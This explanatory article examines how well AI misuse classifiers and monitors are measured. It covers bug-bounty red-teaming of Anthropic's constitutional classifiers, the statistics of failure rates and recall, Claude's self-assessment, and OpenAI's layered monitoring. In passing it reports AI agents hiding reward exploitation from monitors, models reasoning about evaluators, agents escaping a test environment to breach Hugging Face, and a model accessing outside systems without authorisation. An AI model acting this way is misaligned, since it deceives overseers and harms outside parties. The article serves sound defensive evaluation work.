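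To test their prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about weapons of mass destruction. They estimate from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). No report contained all ten answers at even half the detail of an unguarded model's. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, nobody got more than six answers. The prototype also refused many harmless requests, so this result doesn't show that a classifier people would tolerate in daily use could resist attacks as well.

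The same campaign revealed the software bug mentioned earlier, which let text through after the classifier flagged an output. A test that checked only the classifier's scores would have missed the bug, because the classifier had flagged the output correctly.

Models may also behave differently in tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about what an evaluator wants. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in production, so the test remained useful for comparing models. But if a developer measures a detector's recall on bad behaviour from tests, that behaviour may look different in real use.

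### Four systems under attack

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports separate red-teaming campaigns against four of Anthropic's systems. The oldest has one classifier for prompts and another that reads outputs without their prompts. The next has a single exchange classifier, which reads the output together with its prompt. The third is a cascade of two exchange classifiers. The last is the cascade in which a probe screens everything, and the probe and a reader model make the final decision together.

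Testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. For each question, a language model listed the points that a detailed answer would contain. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | High-risk failures | Queries | Failures per million queries | Compute, oldest system = 100 | Refusals on live traffic |
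|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and reader model | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The compute savings are large and don't depend on a few rare events. Whether the refusal rate improved, and by how much, depends on which system is the baseline. The paper compares the last system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems both refused less than the last one.

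The failures also differed in severity. Four of the attacks on the oldest system got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported that these took 27 hours to find on average. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight from the cascade of two exchange classifiers. Experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools, but the table doesn't count their attacks. The result of a bounty programme therefore depends on who takes part. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours and did not work on all eight questions.

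Attacks that get past a detector can also make the model's answers worse. Researchers tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4 while it answered GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers find this difference worrying because it suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

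### One failure in 198,000 queries

The last system has the lowest failure rate in the table, but that rate rests on a single event. Suppose failures occur independently and at a constant rate, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of exactly k failures is e^(−λ)·λᵏ/k!. A 95% interval for λ after one observed failure has these limits:

1. The upper limit is the λ at which one failure or none would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 5.57.
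2. The lower limit is the λ at which one failure or more would have a probability of only 2.5%. Solving 1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025 gives λ = 0.025.

Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 0.13 to 28 failures per million. The same method gives 10 to 32 per million for the oldest system's 13 failures. The intervals overlap from 10 to 28, so the two systems could be equally easy to break.

Two intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the systems directly. The two campaigns found 14 failures in total. The newer system received 22% of the queries, so if both systems failed at the same rate, each failure would have a 22% chance of coming from it. The chance that at most one of the 14 would come from it is then about 15%, which is weak evidence that the newer system fails less often.

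The independence assumption is also doubtful. A tester who finds one weakness may produce several attacks from it, and a tester with an automated tool can submit thousands of queries in the time another takes to write ten. The researchers counted queries only from users whose refusal rate was above 5%, to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. This helps, but queries still take different amounts of effort.

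### Judging an output together with its prompt

The counts are stronger evidence about the exchange classifier as a general design, because the last three systems all use it. Together they had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, or 8.1 per million, compared with 18.7 per million for the system that reads only outputs. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in the same direction would occur about 4.5% of the time. The exchange classifier's own campaign, with two failures, is weak evidence by itself, because a gap like that would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

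One good reason to expect the difference is that some attackers had the model answer in a code that only the prompt explained. In those cases, the harm depends on the prompt and the output together.

However, the campaigns differed in other ways. The oldest system's output classifier was a smaller model than the exchange classifier, so some of the gain may come from model size. The four systems also guarded three different models. For the last two campaigns, Anthropic replaced half of the questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and gave testers sample questions with their marking schemes. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the lower failure rates somewhat more impressive, but they also prevent a direct comparison.

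None of these results is broken down by length. The testers wanted detailed answers to questions, and such answers are far shorter than the billing agent's transcript.

### What a flag rate leaves open

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the last system in shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, scoring real conversations without affecting what users saw. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. Without the second stage, the probe at the same sensitivity would have refused roughly one request in 18 instead of one in 2,000.

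Attackers had no reason to adapt during this trial, because nothing blocked them. The trial could measure the system's cost and how often it would interrupt people, but not how well it would resist attack.

It also couldn't measure recall or the false-positive rate. If p is the share of traffic that is harmful, then

flag rate = p · recall + (1 − p) · false-positive rate

This is one equation with three unknowns. All four rows below give a flag rate of 0.05%.

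| Harmful share of traffic | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 90% | 0.049% |
| 0.05% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.05% | 10% | 0.045% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 0% |

The flag rate limits the false-positive rate, which can't be much above 0.05%. The two rates are close only if harmful outputs are much rarer than flagged ones, and a developer can't learn that from the flag rate. The flag rate puts no useful limit on recall, because a detector that flags nothing has the lowest possible flag rate.

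Changes in a flag rate are just as ambiguous, since fewer flags could mean less misconduct or better concealment. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag a model during reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good results. According to NDTV Profit, OpenAI has seen agents continue to exploit flaws in their rewards while hiding this in their written reasoning. To avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, the company keeps flagged samples in training and doesn't change their rewards.

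### Reading the flagged sessions

The simplest way to learn more is to have people read what the detector flagged. Suppose they read 600 flagged sessions and confirm that 20 were harmful, or about 3%. Even a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% would have a similarly low share of confirmed cases if one session in 5,000 were harmful. Reviewing only flagged sessions leaves recall unknown, because any harmful sessions the detector missed are among those nobody read.

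Whether a flag counts as correct depends on what the reviewers are checking for. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's review after it discovered the missing filters. The company used Claude Sonnet 5 to screen every message sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk for harmful biological content. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible dual uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

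Many of the 1,197 flags may have been right about the content, since red-teamers ask for harmful material on purpose, but hardly any were evidence of misuse by outsiders. Even that conclusion is open to some doubt, because it relies on a sample of 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. If 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about 5% of the time. Anthropic also acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors.

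### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used the monitored model itself as a reader model. After Claude answers, it receives a hidden instruction to assess the conversation. Business Today reports that the assessment can include the kind of harm, its priority, the reason for the flag, and whether Claude refused the request. The flags are reviewed later and don't block anything.

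Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment needs little new computation. It uses about ten extra tokens and accounts for under 2% of computing costs, compared with about 24% for Anthropic's earlier safeguards, according to *অনৈতিক আচরণ শনাক্ত হলে গোপনে কথোপকথন পর্যালোচনা করবে ক্লড*, a Bengali news report from Prothom Alo. The method resembles the added question that Cunningham and colleagues tested, except that Claude writes out its verdict instead of a probe reading it from the activations.

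According to Business Today, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 finds 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a 1% false-positive rate. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce 10,000 false flags, 20 times the total number of flags at the December trial's 0.05% rate. That many false flags would be easier to accept in a system that only sends conversations for review than in one that interrupts users.

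The 78% measures self-assessment's agreement with another classifier, so its recall could be much lower or higher. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the other classifier flags 600 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment flags 468 of those 600, which is 78%. If it also catches 78% of the 400 that the other classifier missed, its recall is 78%. But if those 400 are hard for both detectors and self-assessment catches only 40 of them, its recall is 51%.

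The classifier's false alarms would instead make agreement understate how well self-assessment works. Suppose the classifier flags the same 600 harmful conversations and 150 harmless ones, while self-assessment flags 585 of the harmful conversations and none of the harmless ones. Agreement is still 78%, although self-assessment found nearly all the harm the classifier found and raised none of its false alarms.

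Developers can use two detectors to estimate the total number of harmful conversations, including those both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many turn up in a second catch. If reviewers confirm a harmful conversations from one detector and b from the other, with c on both lists, the estimated total is a·b/c. In the example where self-assessment catches 78% of everything, the lists have 780 and 600 conversations with 468 in common, which gives the correct total of 1,000. In the example with shared blind spots, the lists have 508 and 600, again with 468 in common. The estimate is then 651, so self-assessment seems to have 78% recall when the true figure is 51%.

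The method therefore works only if the detectors' misses are unrelated. If Anthropic built the more compute-intensive classifier from a Claude model, as it did with its Constitutional Classifiers, the two detectors probably miss some of the same outputs.

Prothom Alo reports that self-assessment still detected 90% of fraud and cyberattack threats after researchers removed examples of them from its training data. Claude would have known about fraud from its general training, so this tests whether the system needs its own examples of each harm, not whether it can recognise something wholly new. Self-assessment did worse against deliberate attackers, who got past it in 54% of internal cybersecurity tests in which it was the only safeguard, according to ABP Live, a Hindi-language news site.

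In August 2026, self-assessment flagged over 100,000 cases related to child sexual abuse in live traffic from a single customer, whom Anthropic reported to the authorities. One such customer could heavily affect recall calculated over conversations. A developer who wants to know how many abusers the system finds would have to count customers instead.

### A random sample of what the probes clear

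A detector's misses are hard to find because people rarely read the texts it clears, though OpenAI reads some of them. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a description of its monitoring system, which has four layers, according to NDTV Profit. Probes screen an agent's activity, and a reader model reviews what they flag. If the reader model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent examines the wider record and can run code to check it. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before deciding whether to alert a person.

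The reader model also receives a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says the company is still evaluating whether its probes catch unknown kinds of misconduct.

A random sample of the transcripts that the probes clear makes it possible to estimate recall without labels for all the traffic. Suppose the probes screen a million transcripts and flag 50,000, of which 80 are harmful. A 5% sample of the remaining 950,000 contains 47,500 transcripts. If two of these are harmful, each represents 20, so the probes missed about 40 harmful transcripts. Their estimated recall is 80/(80 + 40), or 67%.

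The estimate is imprecise because it rests on two cases. By the Poisson method used above, two observed cases are compatible with an expected number from 0.24 to 7.2, which corresponds to 5 to 144 missed transcripts and a recall of 94% to 36%. Even if the sample had contained no misses, up to about 60 would remain plausible, because an expected number of three gives an empty sample 5% of the time. Recall could then be as low as 57%.

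A developer can get a better estimate from the same amount of reading by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Suppose 30 of the 40 missed transcripts are among the 20,000 with the highest scores. Reading half of those 20,000 and 4% of the rest means reading 47,200 transcripts, slightly fewer than before. Each case found in the high-scoring group counts as two, and each case from the rest counts as 25. The standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from about 28 to about 16. The low-scoring group still needs a sample because a new kind of harm may not raise the probes' scores.

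The sample also has to be labelled correctly. If the reader model catches 70% of harmful transcripts in both groups, its misses cancel out and the estimate of the probes' recall is still about right. The whole system's recall is lower, because the reader model misses some of the harm that reaches it. If the reader model misses the same kinds of harm as the probes, that harm goes uncounted and the estimate will overstate the probes' recall.

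The news accounts give no counts from OpenAI's sample and no recall or false-positive rate for any layer. OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning runs and its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, skip the random sampling and go straight to the reader model.

In the longest transcripts, detection depends heavily on what each layer can read. Diario TI reports that the reader model gets the same context the agent had when it acted, while the investigating agent can read the agent's whole history. If the billing agent still had the approval for supplier A in its context when it paid supplier B, the reader model would see both the approval and the payment. If the billing agent had already summarised its earlier work and left out the approval, only the investigating agent could find it, and the investigating agent starts only after the reader model flags something.

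### Transcripts that no monitor read

OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the real breach. However, this was a test on a fixed case, and OpenAI had strengthened the monitors because of it. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check.

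Better evidence comes from a real incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The incident shows that the system can catch a new problem quickly, but not how often it does, because only the problems that somebody notices become known.

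OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for the internal cybersecurity tests where the July attack began, so they could not have detected it there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its own records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and disclosed three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic later explained that its search for relevant transcripts had missed one set. It found that set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the set contained a fourth case, from January 2026.

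A random sample of cleared transcripts can't reveal harmful transcripts that never reached the detector, because it includes only those the detector received. If a detector has 90% recall on the transcripts it receives, but a tenth of all harmful transcripts never reach it, the developer will catch 81% of all harmful transcripts. Recall computed from the detector's own records will still be 90%.
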